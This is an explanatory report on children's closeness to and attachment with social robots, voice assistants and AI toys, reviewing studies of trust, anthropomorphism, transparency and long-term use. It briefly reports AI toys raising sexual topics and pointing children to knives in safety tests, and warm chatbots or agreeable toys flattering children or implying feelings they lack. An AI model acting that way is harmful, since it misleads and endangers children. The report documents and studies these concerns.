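# Long-term developmental effects of children's attachment to responsive artificial companions

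## What would it mean for a child to be attached to a machine?

Responsive companions are robots, voice assistants and toys that answer a child and are sold or used as company. Children have long loved dolls and stuffed animals, but a child talking to a silent doll has to invent both sides of the conversation. A responsive companion supplies one side. Psychologists, engineers and parents argue about whether children form real bonds with these machines, what kind of bonds they are, and whether years of them would change how a child plays, behaves towards other people or understands them. Most of the research concerns robots and schoolchildren, but the newest products hold open conversation, and some are marketed for four-year-olds.

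### Three kinds of companion

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture or play. In 2021, researchers placed one called Luka, a small owl-shaped robot that scans picture books and reads them aloud, in 20 homes with preschool children. When the team returned in 2025, the children no longer needed help with reading, but families still kept Luka as a keepsake, pet and companion (Zhao, 2025).

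A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud, usually through a phone or speaker. Amazon's Alexa, on sale since 2014, is the best known. In this report, it counts as a companion when a child treats it as company, though Amazon sells it mainly as a helper.

AI toys are newer. They hold open conversations using a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 safety report, including the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The categories sometimes overlap. Miko 3, one of three products in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), is both a robot and an AI toy.

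Voice assistants reach the most children. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* reports that 37% of 3,054 US parents surveyed in May 2025 said their child aged 12 or under used one. Use rises steadily with age, from 12% of children under two to 53% of those aged 11 and 12, according to Pew's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*. Pew asked whether the child "ever" used an assistant, so a toddler who once asked for a song counts the same as one who chats with it every evening.

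The best figure for AI toys comes from a December 2025 poll of 1,004 US parents of children up to age eight by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies young people and technology. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that about 15% had bought such a toy and 49% had bought one or were considering it. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (BSI, 2026) gives a much higher British figure, with 50% of UK children having had an AI toy or learning device bought for them. The two figures are hard to compare because BSI, the national standards body, asked about children up to 16 and gave tablets as an example of such a device. None of these pollsters counted social robots separately.

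### What Bowlby and Ainsworth meant by attachment

Developmental psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than everyday English does, to mean a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a child seeks for comfort and safety. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, drew on studies of animal behaviour to argue that evolution had favoured infants who kept close to a familiar caregiver, since closeness protected them from predators, exposure and attack. *The Emergence of the Disorganized/Disoriented (D) Attachment Classification, 1979–1982*, a history of one branch of the theory, also traces his thinking to his work with children separated from their families by the Second World War.

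Bowlby thought of attachment as a control system, rather like a thermostat. The child keeps track of how available the caregiver is. When something lowers the child's sense of safety, the system switches on and the child cries, clings or crawls towards the caregiver until the child feels safe again. Danger, tiredness, pain, hunger, illness and a strange place all switch it on.

Four kinds of behaviour mark the bond. The list appears in *The Importance of the Secure Base Effect for Domestic Dogs*, since dogs, macaques and even chickens show the same behaviours towards those who rear them:

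1. Seeking closeness: the child stays near the figure and resists leaving.
2. Distress at separation: the child is upset when the figure goes away against the child's wishes.
3. Safe haven: when frightened or hurt, the child goes to the figure for comfort.
4. Secure base: with the figure nearby, the child feels safe enough to go off and explore.

Mary Ainsworth, Bowlby's colleague, who developed ways to observe attachment, considered the secure base the most important of these. She also treated attachment as one kind of affectional bond. An affectional bond is a lasting, emotionally important tie to one irreplaceable figure; the child wants to be near that figure and is distressed by unwanted separation. For Ainsworth, the bond becomes an attachment only if the child also looks to the figure for security and comfort and uses it as a base for exploring. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments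 and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) builds its test for robots on this last condition. Seeking closeness and missing someone are common to many kinds of love, so the safe haven and the secure base are the main features that distinguish attachment.

### Friends, television characters and blankets

Friendship is usually not attachment in Bowlby's sense. According to *Parent-Child Attachment*, an analysis of the concept, his theory distinguishes attachment behaviour, which seeks closeness in distress, from friendly behaviour, which seeks company in general. A child wants a friend's company and may miss the friend badly, but a five-year-old who falls off a climbing frame generally runs past the friend to a parent. Khan and Blagrove cite work in which adolescents made the same distinction between the people they turned to for security and the people they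 spent time with.

Bonds with media figures are one-sided, and psychologists call them parasocial. A television character looks into the camera and greets the viewer, and the child feels known, but the character cannot hear the reply. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, see conversational toys as a break with the past because they can respond to what a particular child has just said, remember it, and praise or console the child.

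The blanket is the hardest case and the closest to a robot. A toddler may insist on one particular blanket, howl while it is in the wash and press it to her face when she is frightened. She seems to show three of the four markers of attachment. But the blanket cannot notice that she is afraid, come closer or fetch help, and any comfort it gives depends on what it means to her. Some psychologists write of "attachment to objects", but they use the term more loosely than Ainsworth did.

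A responsive companion answers like a friend, is always there like a comfort blanket, and has a personality that somebody else wrote, like a television character.

### Close without being attached

Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two children, aged five and six, with an AI stuffed toy they named Gremmy. They tied a bow around its ear, tucked it into a doll's bed and came back to it throughout the day. Days later, one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. Both children clearly liked the toy and may well have called it a friend, but the account doesn't show whether either would have gone to it after a nightmare. If anything, the children took care of the toy, whereas in an attachment the child receives protection.

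So a child can feel close to a machine, want to see it again and be sorry when it goes, without being attached to it in the strict sense. To find out whether a child is attached, a researcher would have to watch what the child does when upset, ideally with both the companion and a parent within reach. Measuring the time they spend together is a poor substitute. Khan and Blagrove point out that in the first study to follow infants as their attachments formed, babies did not reliably choose the person who did most of the feeding and changing.

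Researchers on children and robots have mostly measured things other than attachment. In *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019) reviewed 86 studies for two outcomes, closeness and trust. Closeness is a feeling of connection that could grow into friendship. Trust is the expectation that another will keep promises, and a willingness to rely on the other's knowledge and good intentions. They concluded that children feel closer to robots than to lifeless objects, but less close than to people. This finding concerns liking and connection, which a child can feel strongly toward a robot without ever seeking comfort from it. Khan and Blagrove review five recent papers on human–robot bonds and agree with one of them that no current bond between a person and a robot qualifies as attachment.

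In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) takes the opposite view and argues that users of companion chatbots show all four markers. Users of Replika, a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend or partner, rated it closer to them than any person outside their family. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. Some turned to it when lonely or in crisis. De Freitas grants that the evidence for the secure base is the weakest, consisting of a few studies in which chatbot use was associated with feeling more connected to other people. All of this evidence comes from adults and teenagers, and much of it from adults who had sought out an artificial companion. It makes attachment to a machine plausible in principle, but the findings cannot be carried over to a four-year-old who was given a toy and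 has a parent in the next room.

Some engineers are deliberately trying to build machines that can serve as attachment figures. In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a robot to serve children as a safe haven and secure base, using recordings of 128 pairs of caregivers and children aged two to ten. On their own benchmark, its secure-base behaviour scored 73%, against 78% for human experts. The score measures how well the system's responses match what specialists think a good caregiver would do. Only a study of children with the robot could show whether any child would come to rely on it as a safe haven or secure base.

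### Four ways a bond could affect development

A child's bond with a responsive companion can matter even if it isn't an attachment. The hopes and fears about these companions concern four ways they could affect development, and three of those would work just as well on a child who merely enjoyed the toy.

Displacement is the loss of time or attention that would otherwise have gone to people or other play. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2025), that AI toys risk displacing "human-to-human interactions and time to play with all their senses". Nearly two-thirds of parents polled by Common Sense Media (2026) expected the toys to cut into time outdoors or play such as blocks, dolls and drawing. These are predictions, and the poll did not measure how children spent their time. The loss also depends largely on what the toy replaces, since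 an hour with a little brother is a greater loss than an hour of cartoons.

Carry-over means using a habit learned with a machine when dealing with people. Van Straten and colleagues report the worry that a child who treats a robot as a servant may go on to treat classmates the same way. Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, raises the broader worry that children become like the company they keep. His example is an experiment from the early 1930s in which Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee alongside their baby son and stopped after nine months, when the boy had begun to behave like the chimpanzee. But the experiment involved only one infant, and his playmate was a living animal who was with him all day.

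The third route is that children may form wrong ideas about minds and relationships. A child may believe that the toy has feelings. Grindal notes that preschoolers readily credit nonhuman things with thoughts and intentions, and fewer than half of the parents in BSI's survey thought that their child could tell an AI from a person. But a child who knows that the toy is a machine may still learn from it what a friend is like. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, told Klein that in real relationships "people say 'no,'" hold other views and have to repair things after a mistake. A toy that always agrees gives no practice in any of this. Telling children the truth about the toy would help with the mistaken belief that it has feelings, but might do little to change what they learn from it about friendship.

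Finally, a companion might help a child through practice or comfort. A shy child could rehearse a conversation, and Grindal acknowledges that teenagers already use chatbots this way before a difficult talk. Cambridge researchers who spent a year observing children under five with AI toys thought the toys could support language, but also saw them misunderstand children and respond badly to their emotions, according to CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). Nearly one in five parents in Common Sense Media's poll wanted a toy that would be a friend or give emotional comfort. A child who turned to such a toy in distress would be using it as a safe haven, which is part of attachment in the strict sense, and would be relying on it to respond well to emotions, which the Cambridge team found the toys did poorly.

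### What different studies can show

Evidence for any of these routes depends on how researchers collect it. In a single-session study, each child meets a robot once, perhaps for half an hour, and answers questions afterwards. If researchers randomly assign children to a talkative or a quiet robot and the first group feels closer to it, the talkativeness very probably caused the difference that day. Researchers cannot learn from this design how the children will feel in a month. Children's enthusiasm for a new thing often fades as the thing becomes familiar, which researchers call the novelty effect, and a single session measures that enthusiasm at its peak.

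A study that compares age groups might question four-year-olds and nine-year-olds in the same month. This is quick and shows how the groups differ now, but it doesn't show how any child changes, because the older children also grew up in different conditions. For example, Pew's figures rise from 12% for babies to 53% for children nearing their teens, but they don't trace the path of one child. The 12-year-olds in that survey were born before Amazon sold its first Alexa speaker, and today's babies may follow an entirely different path.

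Panel studies, which question the same children several times, can show whether closeness fades and whether a shift in behaviour came before or after the companion arrived. For *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen returned to 19 of the Luka families after four years and learned from interviews that the owl robot had stayed in homes after its original job ended. But the children were also four years older, and with no comparison group the interviews cannot separate Luka's influence from ordinary growing up. To do that, researchers would have to follow similar children with and without a companion over months or years, preferably assigning the companions at random.

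Long-term studies of children's attachment to artificial companions are rare. Of the 86 studies that van Straten and colleagues reviewed, 60 observed children at one point in time and 24 followed them over a longer period, which can mean weeks or a year. About 67 included children between six and twelve, and in 53 a hidden person controlled the robot at least part of the time. The review covers work up to 2017, before any toy ran on a large language model. Attachment has also received little attention in more recent policy writing. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that when the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, about 5% dealt with relationships and attachment.

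## How do children come to feel close to a robot or talking toy?

There are many short studies, and they give a fair idea of what first makes a child warm to a robot. Van Straten and colleagues reviewed 86 studies, looking for factors associated with closeness or trust. Some candidate factors were features of the robot, such as its responsiveness, expressiveness and role. Others were ways it interacted with the child, such as confiding something, showing emotion or mentioning an earlier meeting.

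Children tended to feel closer to robots that responded to them, showed emotion or tried to get better acquainted. They also felt closer to a robot that seemed younger and less able than themselves. Touching the robot or holding its hand seemed to matter more than the robot simply having a body. Children felt less close to a robot with a flat, inexpressive manner, but making an expressive robot more expressive did not increase closeness. Responsiveness was the only factor clearly linked to trust, which few teams had studied.

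Most of what makes children feel close to a robot takes little technology. A researcher can make a robot seem younger than a child by introducing it that way. Responsiveness was harder to achieve without a hidden person controlling the robot, but a language model can now provide it in any toy with an internet connection.

The evidence behind these links is thin. Half the studies had 27 children or fewer, every team recruited whichever children were available, and 40 of the studies used Nao, a small humanoid robot made by SoftBank. Only one team had directly examined whether a child's state of mind during a meeting was related to wanting to be friends, and it found that more engaged children were more eager for friendship.

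### What the questionnaires ask

The measures were weak too. Researchers often did not define closeness before measuring it, and they interpreted the same behaviour differently. A smile counted as enjoyment in one study and as engagement in another. What children told researchers often did not match how they behaved with the robot. In many studies nearly every child gave the robot top ratings. Researchers usually took this as real enthusiasm, but some children may just have been polite.

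*Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) presents three short questionnaires, tested with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. The closeness questionnaire has five statements about the robot Nao, including "Nao is a friend", "I feel comfortable around Nao" and "Nao and I are a good match". The four trust statements cover whether the child feels that Nao is honest, is trustworthy and can keep a secret. Children answer on a five-step scale drawn as bars of rising height. The team avoided smileys because a smiling face hints at which answer adults would like.

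The third questionnaire covers perceived social support, for example whether the child could count on Nao when in trouble. Of the three, it comes closest to measuring whether the robot is a safe haven, though the child only imagines the trouble. Experiments on what makes children warm to robots have mostly used the closeness and trust questionnaires. The children who helped test these were at least seven, so a four-year-old may not be able to rate her feelings for a toy on a five-point scale.

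### Questions and confidences

Friendships between people grow as each person asks about the other and gradually reveals more. In *On sharing and caring*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) tested whether a robot can build closeness with children in the same two ways. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 293 children aged 7 to 10 each asked a Nao robot eight set questions, such as how old it was and whether it had brothers and sisters. The robot answered some children with plain facts. It confided in the others, telling them, for example, that the researchers would replace it with a newer robot if it began to malfunction, and adding that it did not usually talk about such things. In each group, the robot asked half of the children four of the questions in return.

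The robot's questions slightly increased children's trust in it. The questions also made children more inclined to believe that the robot could understand what they were thinking, and this belief statistically accounted for the gain in trust. Neither asking questions nor confiding in children changed how close they felt to the robot. Confiding did not raise trust either, and children rated the robot that confided in them slightly lower on understanding their feelings.

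Confidences may still make children feel closer to a robot under other conditions. Each meeting in this study lasted three to four minutes, often with family in the room. The researchers also wanted the robot to be honest, so it could confide only its mechanical weaknesses, which remind a child that it is a machine. A toy with a language model could make up a lonely childhood, but the study did not test invented confidences. Earlier results are mixed. Van Straten and colleagues describe an experiment by Kory Westlund and Breazeal in which a robot told children that it had trouble hearing, and those children were then more eager to befriend robots that cannot hear well. High-school students felt closer to a robot that admitted to worry and loneliness than to one that stuck to facts, and trusted it more. Age may explain part of the difference in results, because sharing secrets becomes more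 important to friendship through the primary years and perhaps well into adolescence.

In the museum study, children rated their closeness to the robot at 3.5 out of 5 on average after four minutes, above the middle of a scale about friendship. This is striking because the researchers had removed nearly every social cue: the robot stood completely still, did not blink and never said hello. Perhaps children need very little from a robot to see it as a friend, or perhaps they rate generously and a score of 3.5 means less than it seems to.

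### Being remembered

In the review of early work, a robot's ability to remember past conversations, as a friend would, showed no clear link with how close children felt to it, and the effect seemed to depend on age. Children reacted badly when a robot knew something about them that it was not supposed to know.

Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, ran the most careful test of memory. At a Dutch school, 46 children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero over two months. Once the researcher started a session, Hero ran the conversation by itself, following a script that three professional writers had helped create, with a running story about training for the Robot Olympics.

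The researchers randomly assigned the children to two groups. From the second session on, Hero used what it had stored about each of the 24 children in the first group. It greeted them by name, mentioned the animal or food they had said they liked, chose topics to match, and repeated the secret handshake each child had helped to invent. With the other 22, Hero held conversations of the same length but gave an ordinary wave, picked topics at random and made generic remarks, so a child who loved sheep might hear that Hero had been learning about dogs. The two versions differed roughly once a minute.

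The two groups felt equally close to Hero after the first and third sessions. By the fifth, closeness had fallen in both groups, but less among the children Hero remembered, who rated their closeness at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.41 in the other group. They were also more eager to continue, at 4.8 compared with 4.3. Of the children Hero remembered, 44% smiled at the secret handshake, while 14% of the other group smiled at the wave. The analysis excluded two children who dropped out, both from the group Hero did not remember.

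The robot's memory slowed the decline in how much children liked it, but did not make them like it more at the start, and the benefit appeared only after several meetings. The children did not confide more in the robot that remembered them, as measured by the number of words in their answers, and they did not feel more similar to it. The experiment also tested several features together. The handshake, which drew the most smiles, is as much a shared ritual as a use of memory. The comparison robot asked children what they liked and then ignored the answers, so some of the difference may come from children's disappointment at being forgotten.

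Ligthart and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which children aged 7 to 10 responded more happily to a robot that remembered things, while those aged 4 to 6 responded more happily to one that did not. If that holds for AI toys, a memory feature might do little for the youngest users, at least at first.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

Responding, asking and remembering may all work partly by making the robot seem more like a person. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, explain this with a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who trace anthropomorphism to three causes. People make sense of unfamiliar things using what they know best, which is other people. They want to predict what a thing will do, and treating it as a person with intentions helps. They also want company, especially when they have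 little of it. A toy that speaks in the first person, adjusts its help to the child and presents itself as a friend can encourage anthropomorphism in all three ways.

Children anthropomorphise robots less as they get older, according to the 2019 review. AI toys for preschoolers therefore reach children at an age when the tendency is strong. But children's social response to a robot does not steadily weaken with age. In *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, children returned a robot's favours much as they returned another child's. Those aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children did, with both the robot and another child.

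It is less clear whether anthropomorphism produces closeness. Van Straten and colleagues found no consistent link between them in the early studies. A single measurement may also pick up a novelty effect, so *How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (2024) took six measurements. The best test is to make a robot seem less human and see whether children feel less close to it, which researchers in Amsterdam have done three times.

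### What happens when someone says it is only a machine

Earlier teams tried to show children how a robot works by letting them control it or watch someone program it, but the children still thought it had feelings and free will. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, suspected that this approach failed because a child can accept that people built a robot and still believe it has a mind. They decided to tell children directly that the robot had no mind.

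In one experiment, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with the robot Nao, which chatted, played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside each child and interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children what the robot lacked. When Nao asked about a favourite colour, she said that robots have no favourite things. When it talked about people being happy after a match, she said that Nao was plastic and wires and could not be happy or sad. Near the end she turned the robot to face the wrong way, and the child watched it carry on. She made remarks of the same length to the other half, about colours, football or fairy tales. A research assistant controlled the robot out of the child's sight, and it said the same things to every child.

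The children then rated the robot from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

| What the child rated | Heard other remarks | Heard what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It thinks, chooses and has feelings | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| It is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences except the one in closeness were statistically significant. Children's belief that the robot had a mind fell sharply, while their trust in it fell slightly but stayed high. The researchers suggest that trust may have fallen because the children thought the robot less honest in general, or because they felt it had kept quiet about what the experimenter was telling them. On closeness, they note that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and imaginary friends,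 so a companion need not be human, or even alive, for a child to feel friendly towards it.

That result did not fully hold up in *Transparent robots* (2023). If it had, it would have meant that honest labels protect children from false beliefs without reducing their affection. In the study, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either did or did not tell them it was a machine without human psychological capacities. The children who were told trusted the robot less and also felt less close to it.

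The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the explanation's effect could have come through children's beliefs about the robot. The method combines how much the explanation weakened a belief with how strongly that belief was linked to closeness or trust. Children who learned that the robot had no thoughts or feelings saw it as less human and less like themselves. The drop in anthropomorphism (seeing the robot as human) accounted for part of the fall in both closeness and trust, while the drop in perceived similarity accounted for part of the fall in closeness only. But the researchers could randomly assign only the explanation, not children's level of anthropomorphism, so children who already liked the robot may have rated it as more human for that reason.

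There is a stronger reason to doubt that anthropomorphism fully explains why children feel close to robots. In the 2020 experiment, children's belief that the robot could think, choose and feel dropped by almost two points out of five, but their closeness to it barely changed. If closeness depended heavily on that belief, it should have dropped too. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne had 168 children aged 7 to 10 meet a Nao robot once. Children who could see a person controlling the robot thought it less human and less independent than the other children did, but felt just as close to it and trusted it as much. When the robot described itself, children saw it as less similar to themselves, but again their closeness and trust did not change.

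The obvious difference in 2023 was that the robot described its own limitations. In 2020 the researchers deliberately had an adult do this, partly because children find adults more credible and partly because a robot that explains it has no self-awareness appears to have some. When an adult corrects a cheerful robot, the robot stays cheerful and the child can go on enjoying it, but a robot that keeps bringing up its own shortcomings may be worse company. This is only a guess, because none of the three experiments had an adult and a robot deliver the same message to different children.

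Sample size may also have played a part. The 2020 team planned their study to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from child to child. They observed a gap in closeness of about a fifth of a standard deviation, in the same direction as the later result. A study of 144 children would usually miss a real effect that small, while one of 276 has a better chance of detecting it. The two results, closeness unchanged in the first study and lower in the second, therefore conflict less than they seem to. The safest reading is that telling a child of eight or nine what a robot lacks reliably changes what the child believes about it, often lowers trust, and reduces closeness a little or not at all. The University of Amsterdam (2021), describing van Straten's doctoral thesis, wrote that children may make friends with a robot even if they understand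 that it is not alive.

### Voice assistants and language models

Voice assistants are widely used, but there is little research on children's feelings for them. Jayathilake and Ma describe the work that applies Epley's theory to voice assistants as mainly conceptual. Its main idea comes from Festerling and Siraj, who argue that children who treat an assistant as a person are doing more than making a playful mistake. They suggest that these children are growing up with things that combine human and nonhuman qualities in new ways, which may change their sense of what counts as human.

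Exposure to talking devices starts early. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), a study of 23 families, found that 12 of the 21 children with data on smart speakers used one daily. Only two children had ever used an AI chatbot, and one had a smart toy. With so few users, the researchers did not test whether experience with technology was related to how human the chatbot seemed. Daily use is also a poor guide to closeness. An assistant that only answers requests is responsive, but it doesn't ask the child about herself or build a shared history with her, which raised trust in the museum and sustained closeness at the Dutch school.

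Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, of children and teenagers using chatbots that run on language models. In 20 of them, the children formed some sort of social tie with the chatbot. Some saw it as a teacher or teammate, others as a close friend to tell secrets to, and a few as a parental figure. Romantic ties appeared only among adolescents. Ten studies used characters that were not human, such as an emu, a penguin, a friendly tree or a cartoon cat, and children still responded to them as social partners. Jayathilake and Ma suggest that well-coordinated speech and movement may matter more than a human appearance.

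But these themes come from what other researchers reported, mostly after one or a few sessions, and they do not show how strongly any feature affects a child. The studies also concentrate on ages 6 to 12, and 12-year-olds appear in more of them than any other age. Children under six, the market for many AI toys, are among the least studied.

In the clearest recent experiment with a language model, *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, in random order, two written chats in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used a style the researchers call relational, saying that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and mentioned that AI does not have feelings.

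The adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human-like (4.0 against 3.3 out of 5), more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64) and above all emotionally closer (3.6 against 2.8). Kim and colleagues conclude that the two chatbots were about equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference, 4.3 against 3.9, was larger than the difference in trust, so the adolescents may have found the neutral chatbot somewhat less helpful too. Of the adolescents, 67% preferred the relational style and 14% the neutral one, while others wanted neither or were unsure. Among parents choosing for their child, 53% chose the relational style and 29% the neutral one.

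The large gap in closeness seems to conflict with the 2020 robot experiment, where honesty about the machine barely reduced closeness. The results probably differ because the researchers changed different things. In 2020 the robot behaved the same way with every child, and only the information about it varied. Kim and colleagues also removed the chatbot's warmth, so their result may show that children feel closer to a chatbot that speaks affectionately, and little about the effect of disclosure alone. Including a chatbot that was warm and also truthful about having no feelings would have separated the effects of warmth and disclosure. The adolescents were also reading someone else's conversation, and they rated closeness with a single question.

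Kim and colleagues also examined which adolescents preferred the relational style. Compared with those who chose the neutral chatbot, these adolescents had poorer parent-rated family relationships (46.6 against 51.9, where 50 is the average) and reported more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9) and more stress. They also had weaker friendships than adolescents who liked both styles equally. Depressive symptoms did not differ reliably. These results fit the part of Epley's theory in which people who lack company look for it in things. More than half of the adolescents had already used companion apps, but the differences in family relationships, friendships and anxiety remained when the analysis included that use. The researchers measured everything on one occasion, so the poorer relationships may have come before or after the preference for a relational chatbot.

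## Does the bond last?

Most experiments on what makes children warm to a robot lasted an hour or less. To see what happens afterwards, communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam gave several hundred Dutch children a robot to keep and questioned them repeatedly over eight weeks in autumn 2019. Few studies of children and robots have followed so many children so often, and several papers draw on the Amsterdam data.

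### Eight weeks with Cozmo

Cozmo is a toy robot shaped like a small bulldozer. A screen on its front shows a face that can look pleased or angry, and the robot makes speech-like sounds but cannot hold a conversation. It moves by itself and comes with games, and a child can program it. It works only when connected to a phone or tablet.

The research company Kantar recruited the families from a panel of 62,825 that roughly matches the Dutch population. Of 1,574 eligible families with one child aged eight or nine, 688 agreed to take part and 570 filled in the first questionnaire (Kühne, Peter and colleagues, 2024). Kantar picked 385 of the willing families at random to receive a robot, but 58 of these had skipped the first questionnaire, so Kantar added 25 families that had completed it. After the robot arrived, 400 children answered at least one questionnaire. Kühne and colleagues left out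 the 58 and analysed 342, while other papers from the project use 321 children or all 400. More than half the eligible families declined, and those who accepted knew they might get a robot, so the sample probably leans towards families who like gadgets.

The children answered the first questionnaire when they had seen the robot Cozmo only in a 26-second film. In late September they received the robot, played with it for half an hour, and answered again. Four more questionnaires followed, about two weeks apart. Nobody prompted the children to play with Cozmo after that first half-hour, so the researchers could see how much they wanted to. The children kept the robot when the study ended.

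### Most children drifted away

At the start, 82% of the 570 children said they would be interested in using the robot Cozmo at home, according to the University of Amsterdam's summary of Chiara de Jong's doctoral research. Children were more interested if they expected it to be fun, and their interest also depended on how they thought their parents would react and whether their friends would use it. Expecting it to be useful or easy to use made no difference.

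Most children played with the robot Cozmo during the first two weeks. De Jong's team reports in *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) that use then fell, with the steepest drop after two to four weeks. Few children refused the robot from the outset. More often, children tried it and then gave it up, or used it on and off. Slightly under 30% used it consistently for all eight weeks, according to De Jong's thesis, *Children and social robots* (2022).

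The strongest reasons for not using Cozmo were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. According to the university, the decline did not seem to come from the novelty wearing off or from the robot falling short of expectations. But losing interest in Cozmo and preferring other toys is hard to distinguish from the novelty wearing off, especially since the same toys were presumably in the house during the first fortnight, when children were choosing Cozmo over them.

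The usage figures are better than most because the team had the robot's records as well as the children's reports. The children's reports showed the overall pattern well but were less reliable on exactly how much a child had played. Many studies of home robots have only self-reports.

### Belief in Cozmo's mind lasted longer than play

Kühne and colleagues also tracked how much of a mind children in the same homes saw in Cozmo. At each wave, the children rated four statements from 1 to 5: that Cozmo does what it wants, can be happy and angry, knows that it is a robot, and can think for itself. The average rose from 2.88 before they met the robot to 3.42 after half an hour's play. It was still 3.43 two weeks later, then slipped to 3.22 by the end. About a third of the original rise was gone, but the children still saw more of a mind in Cozmo than before they met it.

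The team then used latent class growth analysis, which groups children by how their scores change over time, and found two paths. The end values below are calculated from the model's estimates.

| Group | Before meeting Cozmo | After the first play | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 children | 3.10 | 3.63 | about 3.55 |
| 76 children | 2.14 | 2.71 | about 2.10 |

The 266 children hardly changed their minds after the first day. The other 76 doubted from the start that Cozmo had a mind, briefly warmed to the idea, then went back to doubting it. A model with four groups fitted the data better by some measures, but one of its groups had only 16 children, and the team chose the simpler model with two groups.

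Of the factors the researchers measured beforehand, only exposure to real robots in the media predicted a child's path. Children who had more often seen real robots on television, in books, in magazines or online were more likely to be in the larger group, and each extra point on the five-point exposure scale raised the odds by about 72%. This may be because news reports tend to focus on how advanced robots are. Age and sex made no difference, but all the children were eight or nine. Trouble with other children made no difference either, although Epley's theory suggests that people who lack company should see machines as more humanlike. Kim and colleagues did find that adolescents with weaker friendships tended to prefer the warmer chatbot. In the Cozmo study, however, parents rated their children's trouble with other children, and a child with few friends at school may have plenty of company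 at home.

The early scores are less reliable because children's answers to the four statements were not very consistent with one another, either just after the first play or two weeks later. A child might say that Cozmo could be happy but could not think. Kühne and colleagues suggest that the children were still deciding what sort of thing Cozmo was.

Across the papers, children's play with Cozmo dropped off steeply, while their belief that it had a mind fell by about a fifth of a point. A child could stop playing with Cozmo and still think it had feelings. Neither measure captures closeness. They also don't capture attachment in Bowlby's sense, because nobody recorded what the children did with Cozmo when they were frightened or hurt.

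### Do feelings for a robot feed on themselves?

If a child's feelings for a robot strengthened one another, the bond could deepen over time without any new features. Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Robots as social companions?*, tested one version of this idea with five waves of answers from the 400 children. They looked at perceived companionship, how much the child finds Cozmo good company, and social presence, the sense of being with someone rather than something. Under the theory they tested, people respond socially to a machine that gives social signals. A child who finds Cozmo good company now should therefore feel its presence more strongly later.

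They first used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each child's score at one wave from the same child's scores at the wave before:

presence next time = constant + *a* × presence now + *b* × companionship now

The number *a* measures how stable children's feelings of presence are over a fortnight. The number *b* is the cross-lagged effect. Among children who feel the same presence now, it measures how much more presence those who find Cozmo better company will feel a fortnight later. A matching equation predicts later companionship from earlier presence.

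Suppose Mia loves robots and usually rates both presence and companionship with Cozmo at 4 out of 5, while Tom usually rates both at 2. In week two, Mia is tired and Tom is in a good mood, and both rate presence at 3. Their companionship scores stay at 4 and 2. By week four, their presence ratings are back to 4 and 2. An analyst sees that the children had equal presence in week two and that the one with more companionship had higher presence by week four, and so gets a positive *b*. But neither child's companionship score changed. The positive *b* reflects only that Mia is generally keener on Cozmo than Tom is.

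A random-intercept cross-lagged model deals with this by estimating each child's usual level and analyzing only departures from it. It tests whether Mia, after a week when she finds Cozmo better company than usual, later feels more presence than usual. That is much closer to what people mean when they say that one feeling leads to another.

In Sharan and colleagues' simpler statistical model, companionship predicted later presence about half of the time, and presence generally did not predict later companionship. When they separated lasting differences between children from changes within each child, they found no consistent link over time. Much of the apparent influence probably came from some children being warmer towards Cozmo all along.

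The result gives another reason to doubt that children like a robot more because it seems lifelike. It does not show that companionship has no effect, because questionnaires given two weeks apart would not detect an influence that works within a single afternoon, and by the later waves many of the children were hardly playing with the robot.

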